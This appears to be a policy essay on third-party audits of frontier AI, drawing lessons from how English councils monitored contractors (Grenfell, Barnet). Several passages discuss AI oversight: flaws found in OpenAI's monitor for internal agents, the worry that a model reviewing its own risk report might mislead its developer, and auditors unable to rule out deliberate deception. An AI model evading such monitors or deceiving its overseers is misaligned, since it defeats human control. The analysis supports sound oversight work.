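To confirm a developer's results, an assessor might repeat a test with the same prompts and scoring, especially if the result was close to a danger threshold. Another might ask whether the test measures the right thing, since a model that scores well on questions about pathogens may know a lot of microbiology without being much help to someone building a weapon. A reviewer can also look for weak steps anywhere in the argument from the test results to the decision to release the model. The Forum admits that repeating tests takes a lot of time and computing power,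 and that developers may be unable to share everything an assessor would need.

In the Forum's account, the developer remains in charge. It brings in assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Their work complements its internal processes but does not replace them. The Forum explicitly excludes broader auditing and compliance with regulations, and its examples mostly concern extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

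The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, focuses on the people AI might harm. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warned that a badly built system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

The Forum's approach addresses the warning about how harm arises fairly well, because it lets assessors choose their own methods and look for failures the developer missed. It does worse on the harms that affect people most, since a developer could follow the Forum's advice closely without ever asking an outsider whether its chatbot encourages lonely teenagers to harm themselves. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, include self-harm and addiction among the risks an auditor should cover.

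Whether assessments protect companies more than the public depends on how the companies use them. If a developer asks an outsider to confirm one biological-weapons test and then advertises an "independent safety assessment", customers may think the assessor examined much more. Desai, who sells assessments, makes almost the same complaint as the Center. She wants assessors to state in every report what they examined and what they left out.

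### New York City's hiring audits

The Center cites Local Law 144, a 2021 New York City law, as its example of a badly drawn duty. The law requires employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to have an independent bias audit of the software from within the past year and to publish a summary.

The auditor's main task is to compare selection rates between groups, using simple arithmetic. Suppose the software recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, and the women's *impact ratio* is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Auditors make similar comparisons for race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software. It also does not require auditors to look at age or disability, or to check whether the software picks people who are good at the job.

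Many employers may not need an audit. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human judgement. A company whose recruiters treat the software's ranking as one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply, and an applicant would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

Five years after the city passed the law, the Center concluded that the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed how employers behave. The Center is right to be cautious, because weak enforcement could have had the same effect. But the narrow scope also makes enforcement harder, because an inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or has concluded that its software is exempt.

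AI developers will have even more freedom under the accord, since they can choose which models, risks and controls the auditor examines. A frontier audit could therefore resemble a New York bias audit, reporting an accurate number but leaving out most of what worries people.

### Turning "very low risk" into a clause

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a "very low" catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and later updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

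An auditor cannot test "very low" as it stands. One reader might take it to mean one chance in a hundred and another one in a million, and neither knows what evidence would prove it wrong. A contract would need something more like this invented clause:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, the company's models improved at less than twice their 2025 rate on tasks the auditor chose. The auditor tested every model staff used, released or not. If the auditor's margin of error includes a doubling, the company has not met the standard. The finding lapses after 90 days, or sooner if the company starts to use a more capable model.

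The clause requires a measurement of speed because of the fear that AI could improve AI faster than a developer can update its safeguards. It also prevents some evasions, since the company cannot leave out its internal models, choose easy tasks or quote the result for years.

The sentence about the margin of error deals with the problem in Anthropic's August report. Suppose an auditor estimates the speed-up at 1.97, give or take 0.2, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.77 to 2.17. The company fails under this clause because that range extends above two, though it would pass if the clause required only a best estimate below two.

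However, the clause leaves out much of the original claim. "Very low" described the chance of a catastrophe, which the clause does not mention. A developer could pass by improving its models slowly and still lose control of one it already had. A developer with excellent safeguards would fail if it improved its models quickly. A sudden jump in one dangerous skill, such as hacking, could also not show up in an average over many tasks.

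The auditor would have to be able to mark the tasks, so most of them would be well-defined. Deciding which research is worth doing may matter more to the speed of progress, but it is much harder to score. A company could also meet the clause by waiting until 1 July, the day after the test period ends, to give staff a powerful new model. Council contractors looked for gaps like this, and a developer's lawyers would probably be at least as good at finding them.

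The clause resembles an output standard for a clean street, while the original claim was about an outcome. Councils rarely managed to specify outcomes, but they could at least see afterwards whether the drains had flooded. Nobody can check the clause against experience when the catastrophe has never happened.

A contract could keep the testable clause and also require the auditor to report anything else it thinks makes the broader claim doubtful. METR did something like this in November, when it agreed that the risk had been low but added that Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. This requirement would cover some of what the clause misses, such as the model held back until 1 July. But the company could not easily prove that an auditor had neglected the requirement, and it might not want to prove it.

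## How councils monitored their contractors

A specification only helps a council if the council checks the work against it. Under compulsory competitive tendering (CCT), the client side was responsible for these checks, and its officers had four main sources of information.

| Source | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sample inspections | An officer visits some of the streets or classrooms and compares them with the specification | Most of the work goes unseen, and crews may learn where inspectors go |
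| Complaints | Residents or head teachers report bad work | People report only what they notice, and may give up if nothing happens |
| The contractor's returns | The contractor reports the rounds or repairs it has completed | The contractor is marking its own work |
| Performance indicators | The council tracks figures such as rent arrears against targets | Anything without an indicator is easy to neglect |

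If an inspector finds an unswept lane, the client side can issue a default notice, which records the failure and usually gives the contractor a set time to put it right. If the contractor does nothing, the council can deduct money from its payment where the contract allows. After repeated defaults the council can terminate the contract, but it then has to find another contractor quickly or rebuild its own workforce to keep the bins emptied.

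When a council made a deduction from its own direct service organisation (DSO), the money only moved from one council account to another. The deduction could still harm the DSO, because ministers could close a DSO that missed its financial target.

### What the client side cost

The Audit Commission surveyed client-side costs for its report *Realising the Benefits of Competition* (1993). According to the Centre for Public Services, these costs averaged 8.2 per cent of the cost of a service, or £82,000 on a £1m contract. They ranged from 1.1 per cent for education and welfare catering to 12.5 per cent for vehicle maintenance. One possible reason for the gap is that checking whether brakes were serviced properly requires a mechanic, whereas children and teachers can tell that a lunch is bad without the council paying anyone to inspect it.

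Only part of this money paid for monitoring. Bristol, which sold its DSO to Sita in 1994, kept a client side of 16 people, who spent about a third of their time monitoring the contract, a third dealing with the public and a third planning improvements. If client staff in other councils divided their time in the same way, those councils spent less than 3 per cent of the cost of a service on checking it.

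This may explain why the Centre called client-side spending "largely unproductive" but also said that few councils had put enough resources into monitoring. Both could be true if most of the money went on other duties. The Centre also argued that a client officer checking a DSO's work duplicated what the DSO's own supervisors did. That is partly right, but a supervisor whose unit has to meet a financial target has less reason than a client officer to report a skipped street.

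Councils that sold whole departments relied even more on their few remaining experts. In its 1997 study of such transfers, the Centre for Public Services found high monitoring costs in most of the councils it examined. Ealing set up 37 client posts to oversee the company that had taken over its technical services. Only eight were new, and the extra cost in the first year was just over £220,000, less than 1 per cent of a contract worth about £26m a year.

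Ealing's officers did find problems, including that the company had cut the number of meals-on-wheels vans, so deliveries could run as late as 3.30pm. Berkshire started with 20 staff overseeing its highways and planning contract and added seven after it emerged that the contractor, Babtie, had charged twice for some work. In Portsmouth, a senior monitoring officer admitted that nobody monitored equal opportunities in the council's £17m contract with Amey, and wasn't sure whether the contract had a clause on the subject.

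### When it pays to skip the work

Suppose a contractor saves £100 by skipping a task. The council inspects 5 per cent of tasks at random and deducts £500 for each one it finds undone. The expected penalty is 5 per cent of £500, or £25, so the contractor gains £75 on average each time it skips one.

Over 1,000 skipped tasks, the contractor would save £100,000. The council would catch about 50 of them and deduct £25,000.

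In general, skipping pays as long as

*S > p × q × D*

where *S* is the saving, *p* the chance of an inspection, *q* the chance that a failure the inspector finds leads to a deduction, and *D* the deduction. The example above assumes that the council always deducts, so *q* is 1.

| Tasks inspected | Failures found that lead to a deduction | Deduction | Expected penalty | Contractor's average gain |
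|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | £500 | £25 | £75 |
| 20% | All | £500 | £100 | £0 |
| 5% | All | £2,000 | £100 | £0 |
| 5% | One in ten | £500 | £2.50 | £97.50 |
| 100% | One in ten | £500 | £50 | £50 |

Skipping tasks stops being profitable if the council inspects 20 per cent of them or raises the deduction to £2,000. Inspecting four times as many tasks means paying for more inspectors. A bigger deduction doesn't require more inspectors, but firms might refuse to sign or raise their prices to cover the risk. English courts in the 1990s also would not enforce a deduction that was far more than a reasonable estimate of the council's loss, so £2,000 for one unswept lane would have been hard to defend.

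The last two rows matter most. If officers deduct money for only one failure in ten, a contractor profits from skipping work even when they inspect everything. Some evidence suggests that deductions were rare. In 1993 the Local Government Management Board, a national body that served councils, found that only 8 per cent of private contracts and 6 per cent of DSO contracts had led to a financial default or a withheld payment. In the same year Walsh and Davis's interviewees reported a noticeable failure to perform in 78 per cent of cases. If the two samples were similar, only about one failing contract in ten cost the contractor any money.

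The Centre for Public Services said that many firms budgeted for a certain level of deductions, as the calculation predicts. A firm that expects to lose £25 on each skipped task can treat the deduction as a fee. The Centre also concluded, less convincingly, that councils were paying for services they did not get. Some probably were, but a contractor that swept the lane after receiving a default notice had delivered the service, though late.

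The sum leaves out other reasons for a firm to do the work properly. Complaints can make it almost certain that the council will find out about a missed bin, and the firm may fear losing the contract at the next tender. Bad publicity can also make a firm improve when the contract doesn't. Bristol's client officer told the Centre for Public Services that the council had few strong sanctions unless the contract was in total chaos, because tendering again would be very expensive and politically difficult. Sita had made more than 60 staff redundant, and residents were complaining about their refuse collection. Headlines in the local paper eventually forced the company to improve.

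### How often contracts failed

Walsh and Davis's figure of 78 per cent probably includes many brief lapses. The usual complaints were about poor, incomplete or late work. Nearly all the building cleaning contracts had a noticeable failure at some point, but the Centre for Public Services reports from the same study that contractors were missing the required standard in only about a third of cases. Many cleaning contractors may therefore have failed and then recovered, perhaps because client officers complained.

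The most quoted count of serious failures comes from the Public Service Privatisation Research Unit, which worked for trade unions. Its *Disaster for Quality* (1992) analysed more than 5,000 council and health service contracts. One in ten of those that went to private firms had been terminated, and 23 per cent had suffered problems.

The first figure is probably more reliable because the sample is large and termination is a definite event, whereas a "problem" could be anything from a run of complaints to a large fine. But neither figure gives a failure rate for councils under CCT, because the unit also counted hospital contracts. The Centre's summary also leaves out how long the contracts had been running, and losing one in ten over a decade would be much less alarming than losing that many within two years. The unit may have heard more about bad contracts than good ones, since union members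 had reason to report the bad ones, though it may also have missed some quiet terminations.

The unit also estimated that private firms' CCT contracts failed four and a half times as often as in-house ones. That is hard to reconcile with the Management Board's figures for deductions, which were almost the same for both. In-house teams may have been better at avoiding serious failures. But councils may also have been slower to dismiss their own staff than an outside firm, and a count of terminations can't distinguish between these explanations.

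Councils did carry out the threat of termination, at least for school cleaning. In a March 1991 survey by the unit, half of the private contracts had been problematic and councils had terminated more than a fifth. Councils may have been more willing to terminate these contracts because they could replace a cleaning firm fairly easily, whereas Bristol had sold its whole DSO to one company.

### Kensington and Chelsea's housing company

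Kensington and Chelsea council was experienced at hiring contractors. By 1992 it had contracted out nearly all its manual services, according to *Competition, Cuts and Contractors* (1992), a union-linked report on three Conservative boroughs. In 1996 it handed management of its housing to the Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), a separate company whose board members were mostly residents.

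The TMO was managing Grenfell Tower when a fire there killed 72 people in June 2017. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024) examined many causes, including the council's building control, and investigated how the council had supervised the TMO.

On paper, the council had a fairly thorough system for monitoring the TMO. Each year it agreed performance indicators with the TMO, reviewed the results and reported them to a scrutiny committee of councillors. The council's internal auditors could also spend up to 100 days a year on the TMO.

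None of the indicators concerned fire safety, although the council and the TMO knew the TMO was late in finishing work that fire risk assessments had called for. Laura Johnson, the council's director of housing, told the Inquiry that the indicators focused on the "big six" matters and that councillors received information about fire risk assessments in other reports. But the TMO's health and safety manager, Janice Wray, drafted the health and safety sections of those reports. The Inquiry concluded that she was "effectively writing her own reference". Another council manager accepted that the reports contained no independently verified information about the TMO's performance.

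Until 2016 two council officers oversaw the TMO's general housing services. The council then made one redundant and left the post empty to save money. Responsibility for monitoring health and safety was also unclear. Wray thought the council's corporate safety adviser and its main safety committee were the primary monitors. Johnson said that the housing department had not monitored health and safety at the TMO, and had not known that the TMO's annual safety report went to the corporate safety manager.

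The audits were not much better. An audit of fire risk assessments was due in 2012, but the Inquiry found no evidence that it took place. In 2013 the auditors rated the TMO's health and safety management "limited", then raised the rating to "satisfactory" after a follow-up that December. In March 2016 they gave it the best rating, "substantial", after a high-level audit with a budget of ten days. Less than three months earlier, the London Fire Brigade had served an enforcement notice on the TMO for breaches of fire safety law at another of its blocks, Adair Tower.

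In 2009 the fire brigade considered the TMO's own fire risk assessments so poor that it indicated it would take enforcement action against both the TMO and the council. The TMO then hired Salvus Consulting, which reported that September that the TMO was breaching fire safety law in 19 respects. The TMO's chief executive, Robert Black, knew of the report. Wray's paper for the December board meeting mentioned that a consultant had set out a framework for fire safety, but left out all 19 breaches.

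Councillors also received incomplete information. In a March 2010 report for the scrutiny committee, Black, Johnson and a third person explained that the TMO and the council had changed their approach because the fire brigade's requirements were becoming stricter, but they did not mention the threat of enforcement. In November 2015, after a fire at Adair Tower, Black told councillors that the fire doors had worked well, but not that the brigade had issued a deficiency notice for the building 19 days before the fire.

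The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that Black had consistently withheld such information from the board and the council. He could not explain several of the omissions, and denied deliberately concealing a possible prosecution. Whatever his motives, the system was weak because the TMO's managers could decide how much outside criticism reached the council. The council could have required assessors to send it their reports directly.

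The council also had warnings of its own, so concealment does not explain everything. It commissioned an investigation into residents' complaints in 2008. The next year, the retired solicitor Maria Memoli made 34 recommendations, including that the council should be more robust in making sure the TMO could carry out major works. The Inquiry saw little sign that the TMO had changed over the following eight years.

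An officer who counted only formal complaints would also have missed most of the residents' concerns. Shahid Ahmed, who chaired the tower's leaseholders' association, told the Inquiry that he had no faith in the complaints procedure and feared reprisals from the TMO, so he sent his letters under another leaseholder's name. Other residents raised fire safety on a blog. Some of these concerns reached the council, and in July 2013 a councillor warned the scrutiny committee that many residents thought the TMO had not taken dangerous power surges seriously.

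Housing Today reports that none of the later fire risk assessments by Carl Stokes, an outside assessor, considered the danger from the TMO's long delays in doing remedial work. An indicator for overdue fire safety work would have shown councillors these delays every year, though it probably would not have exposed the tower's combustible cladding.

Kensington and Chelsea Council says in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report implications for the Council* that it now accepts the Inquiry's findings about it without question. It adds in *The Council's response to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report* that it has set up an in-house fire safety team and uses outside experts for fire risk assessments.

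### Barnet's checks on Capita

Barnet, in north London, relied on one company for much more of its work. From 2013 Capita ran the council's finance department and other back-office services. Re, a joint venture between Capita and the council, ran planning and regeneration services. The contracts were worth around £500m, according to Enfield Independent's *We are doing their job for them fresh questions over Capita contracts*.

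Between July 2016 and December 2017 a Re employee, Trishul Shah, stole more than £2m from the council through 62 false payments. Grant Thornton's *Review of Financial Management Relating to CPO Fraud* (2018) explains the method. Councils sometimes have to compensate owners whose property they buy compulsorily for redevelopment. Shah used a real regeneration project and its budget code, but invented claims for addresses outside the scheme. In some cases he used law firms' letterheads and added his own bank details. He emailed Capita's treasury team to request urgent payments, and the team made them.

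Neither the council nor its contractors caught him. His own bank queried an unusual transaction in December 2017.

Capita's treasury team should have checked that whoever requested a payment had the authority to do so. But there was no formal scheme of financial authorisation to check against, so the team relied on approval limits recorded in Capita's computer system. *Is this end of Capita in Barnet* (2018), a local blogger's post, quotes Grant Thornton calling this inadequate. The blogger adds that internal auditors had raised the subject in 2014. If so, the council had found the weakness two years before the fraud began and had not fixed it.

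The council also knew that its supervision of the contracts was weak. A new chief executive had ordered a review of this supervision in February 2017, but the council had not fully implemented the review when the bank called. Guy Clifton of Grant Thornton later told councillors that the financial controls had fallen below the standard he would expect of a council. The Enfield Independent reported that five safeguards had failed.

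Outsourcing was only one of the causes. Shah had previously worked for the council and for Capita's back-office operation there, and Local Government Lawyer reports that he used his close knowledge of the financial procedures to hide the theft. A trusted insider could have done the same in an ordinary council department, but here a Capita team was checking requests from a Capita joint venture. The new procedure restored the rule that two people must release each payment, and one of them should now come from the council if possible. The treasury team also had to telephone the recipient.

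Barnet UNISON (2018), a union branch that had opposed the outsourcing, said it had warned the council against keeping too "thin" a client side (the staff who oversee the contractors), which had since grown dramatically. If so, the council had originally underestimated how much supervision the contracts would need, although the branch had an interest in saying so.

Barnet Council's *Financial controls* confirms that Capita covered the council's loss from the fraud, and Shah went to prison. The council later negotiated a settlement with Capita and proposed to take back finance and strategic personnel work. A Capita director conceded in a statement in the council's *Urgency Committee report* that some services had not met the expected standard.

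The council's audit committee heard that eight of ten high-priority recommendations on the new controls were in place and a ninth was partly in place, according to Enfield Independent's *Councillors raise alarm over Capita's progress on anti-fraud defences*. The tenth was incomplete because nobody had yet obtained assurance that the controls were working.

### Whether monitoring lagged behind contracting

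For the manual services under CCT, officers noticed failures in most contracts, and councils spent a sizeable sum on their client sides. Critics of outsourcing are therefore only partly right about these services when they claim, as they often do, that councils signed contracts faster than they learned to monitor them. Councils fell behind mainly in making failure expensive for the contractor. A further problem in Barnet and in Kensington and Chelsea was that the councils relied on the organisations they were monitoring to provide essential information or checks.

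These two cases are a poor guide to how common such problems were. The public knows about them in detail because of a fatal fire and a £2m theft, whereas contracts that councils monitored well don't lead to public inquiries.

Some wider evidence suggests that councils paid less attention to contracts once they had signed them. A researcher told the Commons' Communities and Local Government Committee that several people consulted for a study of honesty in council procurement worried that checks became less rigorous after a council awarded a contract. However, the Conservative councillor David Simmonds said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that councils' commercial skills had improved significantly since CCT. He was talking mainly about procurement and tendering, and councils can improve at those without getting better at monitoring contractors.

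Cuts may have undone some of the improvement. *Public service outsourcing* (Eckersley and Ferry, 2019) reports that central government funding for English councils fell by 49 per cent between 2010 and 2018. Councils disproportionately cut back-office work such as performance monitoring. Ministers also abolished the Audit Commission, which had reported on councils' performance. Eckersley and Ferry think these changes probably left councils less able to monitor their contractors, but they had no direct measure of this. They add that a council may have to rely on the contractor for data about an outsourced service.

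Researchers could not establish how much councils outsourced. They searched government and professional sources, spoke to 15 people, and bought a database with more than 120,000 lines on council tenders and contracts from 2012 to 2018. Many entries lacked a price or contract length, and the categories did not match council services. The researchers cite an estimate that only 30 per cent of local government contracts appeared on the government's public register.

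Councils kept no common record of the inspection rate, the failures officers found or the money deducted on each contract. Without one, it is impossible to test the claim fairly or to say whether most councils monitored more like Ealing, which found problems while the contract was running, or like Barnet, which learned of the fraud from a bank.

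## Who checks AI auditors and acts on their findings

Kensington and Chelsea's auditors gave its housing company their best rating for health and safety after an audit too shallow to be much use. An earlier investigator had made many recommendations about the company, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry saw little sign that the company had changed.

An AI safety audit can fail because the auditor does poor work or because nobody acts on good work. Another auditor can discover a badly run test, but only the developer, or someone with power over the developer, can fix the model.

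### Repeating an auditor's work

The most direct check on an auditor is re-performance, in which another team takes the same model, prompts and scoring rules and runs the tests again. The results rarely match exactly. Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 hacking tasks and it solves 60. Another auditor draws 100 fresh tasks from the same pool, and the model solves 52. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

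*√(2 × 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07*

or 7 percentage points, where 0.56 is the average success rate. If nothing has really changed, chance keeps the gap within about 14 points 95 times in 100. The 8-point gap is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. With 1,000 tasks each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, and somebody would have to explain the difference.

Re-performance also requires the developer to keep a copy of the model that the first auditor tested. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. In October 2026 Anthropic was working with the evaluators METR and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. In principle, one of them could repeat another's tests.

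But two auditors can agree on a score that means very little. Peer review addresses this because the reviewer reads the plan, evidence and reasoning and checks whether the conclusion follows. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk from automated AI research was low, and decided that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Repeating the survey would not have revealed most of these problems.

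Outsiders can't easily review METR in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies heavily on evidence the public can't see. During that work, a member of the METR team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was sensible, but the colleague still worked for METR, which needs access to Anthropic. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

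Developers can also ask an AI model for a review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude may be good at finding weak arguments, but its review will hardly reassure a reader who worries that the model might mislead its developer.

### Accreditation and a supervisor for auditors

Accreditation assesses the audit firm rather than a particular audit. A recognised body checks that the firm has competent staff, sound procedures and no serious conflicts of interest, and can later withdraw its approval. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, already sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. Those certificates cover how a company organises its work, as council contractors' quality certificates did, and provide little evidence of whether a frontier model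 is safe.

It is hard to accredit people in a skill that nobody has clearly defined. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. An accrediting body might therefore check qualifications and paperwork instead of skill, because those are what it can check.

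The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Government institutes publish evaluations of frontier models, so the paper overstates its case when it argues that AI safety claims now rely entirely on tests by AI companies or assessors they select. But the claim is accurate for the arrangements that give outsiders the deepest access, including METR's at Anthropic.

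The US accounting profession has a stronger system. It used to rely on firms reviewing each other, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time that Enron, Andersen's client, collapsed. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Any firm that audits a company listed on a US stock market must register with the board. Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and read the working papers behind a selection of their audits. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

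For AI audits, the inspector's right to read the auditor's working papers might matter more than the fines. A developer has much less reason to hide research secrets from an inspector bound to secrecy than from its competitors. The inspector could keep the auditor's evidence confidential and still tell the public whether it supported the auditor's conclusions. But the inspectorate would need staff who understand frontier AI research, and would have to compete for them with developers that can pay far more.

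| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-performance | Mistakes in running or scoring a test | A test that measures the wrong thing | Possible where the developer allows it |
| Peer review | Weak methods and reasoning | Anything the reviewer cannot see | Voluntary |
| Accreditation | Unqualified firms and conflicts of interest | A bad audit by a good firm | California has legislated for a register of auditors; Virginia is studying licences |
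| Supervisor of auditors | Conclusions that the working papers do not support | Faults that matter before the next inspection | The US has none for frontier AI audits |

### What the law requires

Three US states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes them. The coalition campaigns for such laws and helped lawmakers with the Illinois and California measures.

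Illinois went furthest with SB 315, a law that requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access, record-keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks and update it annually.

California began by regulating auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits, while SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for auditors. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how to license auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. Illinois has required audits before any of the three states has decided who is qualified to do them. The companies in the White House accord are also hiring auditors before they have standards.

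In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of 2025. Those that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe, or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The exemption for a failed search is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but a company that doesn't want outside testing may not search very hard.

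The developer chooses the evaluators and sends their reports to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can appoint its own experts, demand changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15m if that is more. METR assesses developers and also gives the AI Office technical help, so the same small group of experts may advise both the AI Office and the developers.

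Members of the US Congress have put forward three AI proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

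| Measure | Who appoints the assessor | Who sees the result | What a bad result could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The public, under the law's publication rules | At least public pressure, and changes to the developer's safety framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whoever orders the audit, from the state register | Depends on the contract until standards exist | Depends on the contract until standards exist |
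| EU code and AI Act | The developer; the Commission can add its own experts | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Compulsory changes, withdrawal of the model or a fine |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The evaluations would come under a federal regulator | The regulator | The government could block the model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | The evaluations would come under a federal regulator | The regulator | The developer could not release the model |
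| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | The government | The regulator | The government could block the model or limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. This would give developers a reason to fix problems found in an audit even if the regulator was slow to act. But most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time.

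### How companies respond to bad findings

Most outside evaluations so far have been done without the backing of such a law. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how companies responded to them. Its four authors collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. One author, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he already favoured stronger outside scrutiny.

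The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The team classed 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the team's criteria for a significant risk.

The team then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. The team found no such response for 154 of the findings (86 per cent).

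Because the test is strict, 14 per cent is probably a low estimate of how often companies act. A company counts as having done nothing if it retrained its model without announcing it, or if it announced a new safeguard without saying who had found the problem. If companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the response rate would be 57 per cent. The Belfer Center study also leaves out confidential assessments, which may have prompted changes before the model was released. Council officers similarly recorded far more failures than penalties, and nobody knows how many contractors improved after a telephone call.

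The figure could also be too high, because a company may announce a fix that does not work. In July 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the system in everyday use, but that METR had not verified this. An auditor can check whether a fix works only if the contract pays for a return visit or the developer allows one.

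The Belfer team found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case. The team recommends formal rules for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes, like those for food, drugs and transport. A simple version would give the developer 30 days to accept or dispute each serious finding and 90 days to fix it. The auditor would then test again.

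Companies sometimes respond to auditors' findings. For example, METR updated its review of the February risk report to account for Anthropic's expected changes. Better reasoning in a report is useful, but it would probably not count as a response in the Belfer study because it does not make the model safer.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The access an auditor gets can change what it finds. METR's work on Anthropic before the autumn of 2026 was mostly quick. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's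 internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

METR's work on the speed of research went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post by a writer who is very worried about AI risk, quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes measures from different stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

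Brinsa reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR therefore had to take many of the test scores on trust. It saw much more than most outside assessors do, but it could not have ruled out a determined attempt to deceive it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, a doubled rate would fall to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

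Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this estimate might be lower because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

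The benchmark evidence alone is thus compatible with almost no acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that a lasting acceleration looks more likely to someone with access to unreleased models.

In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result. It also found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

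### What Anthropic removed

METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see the benchmark estimates, which are ambiguous, but not the evidence that persuaded METR to trust them.

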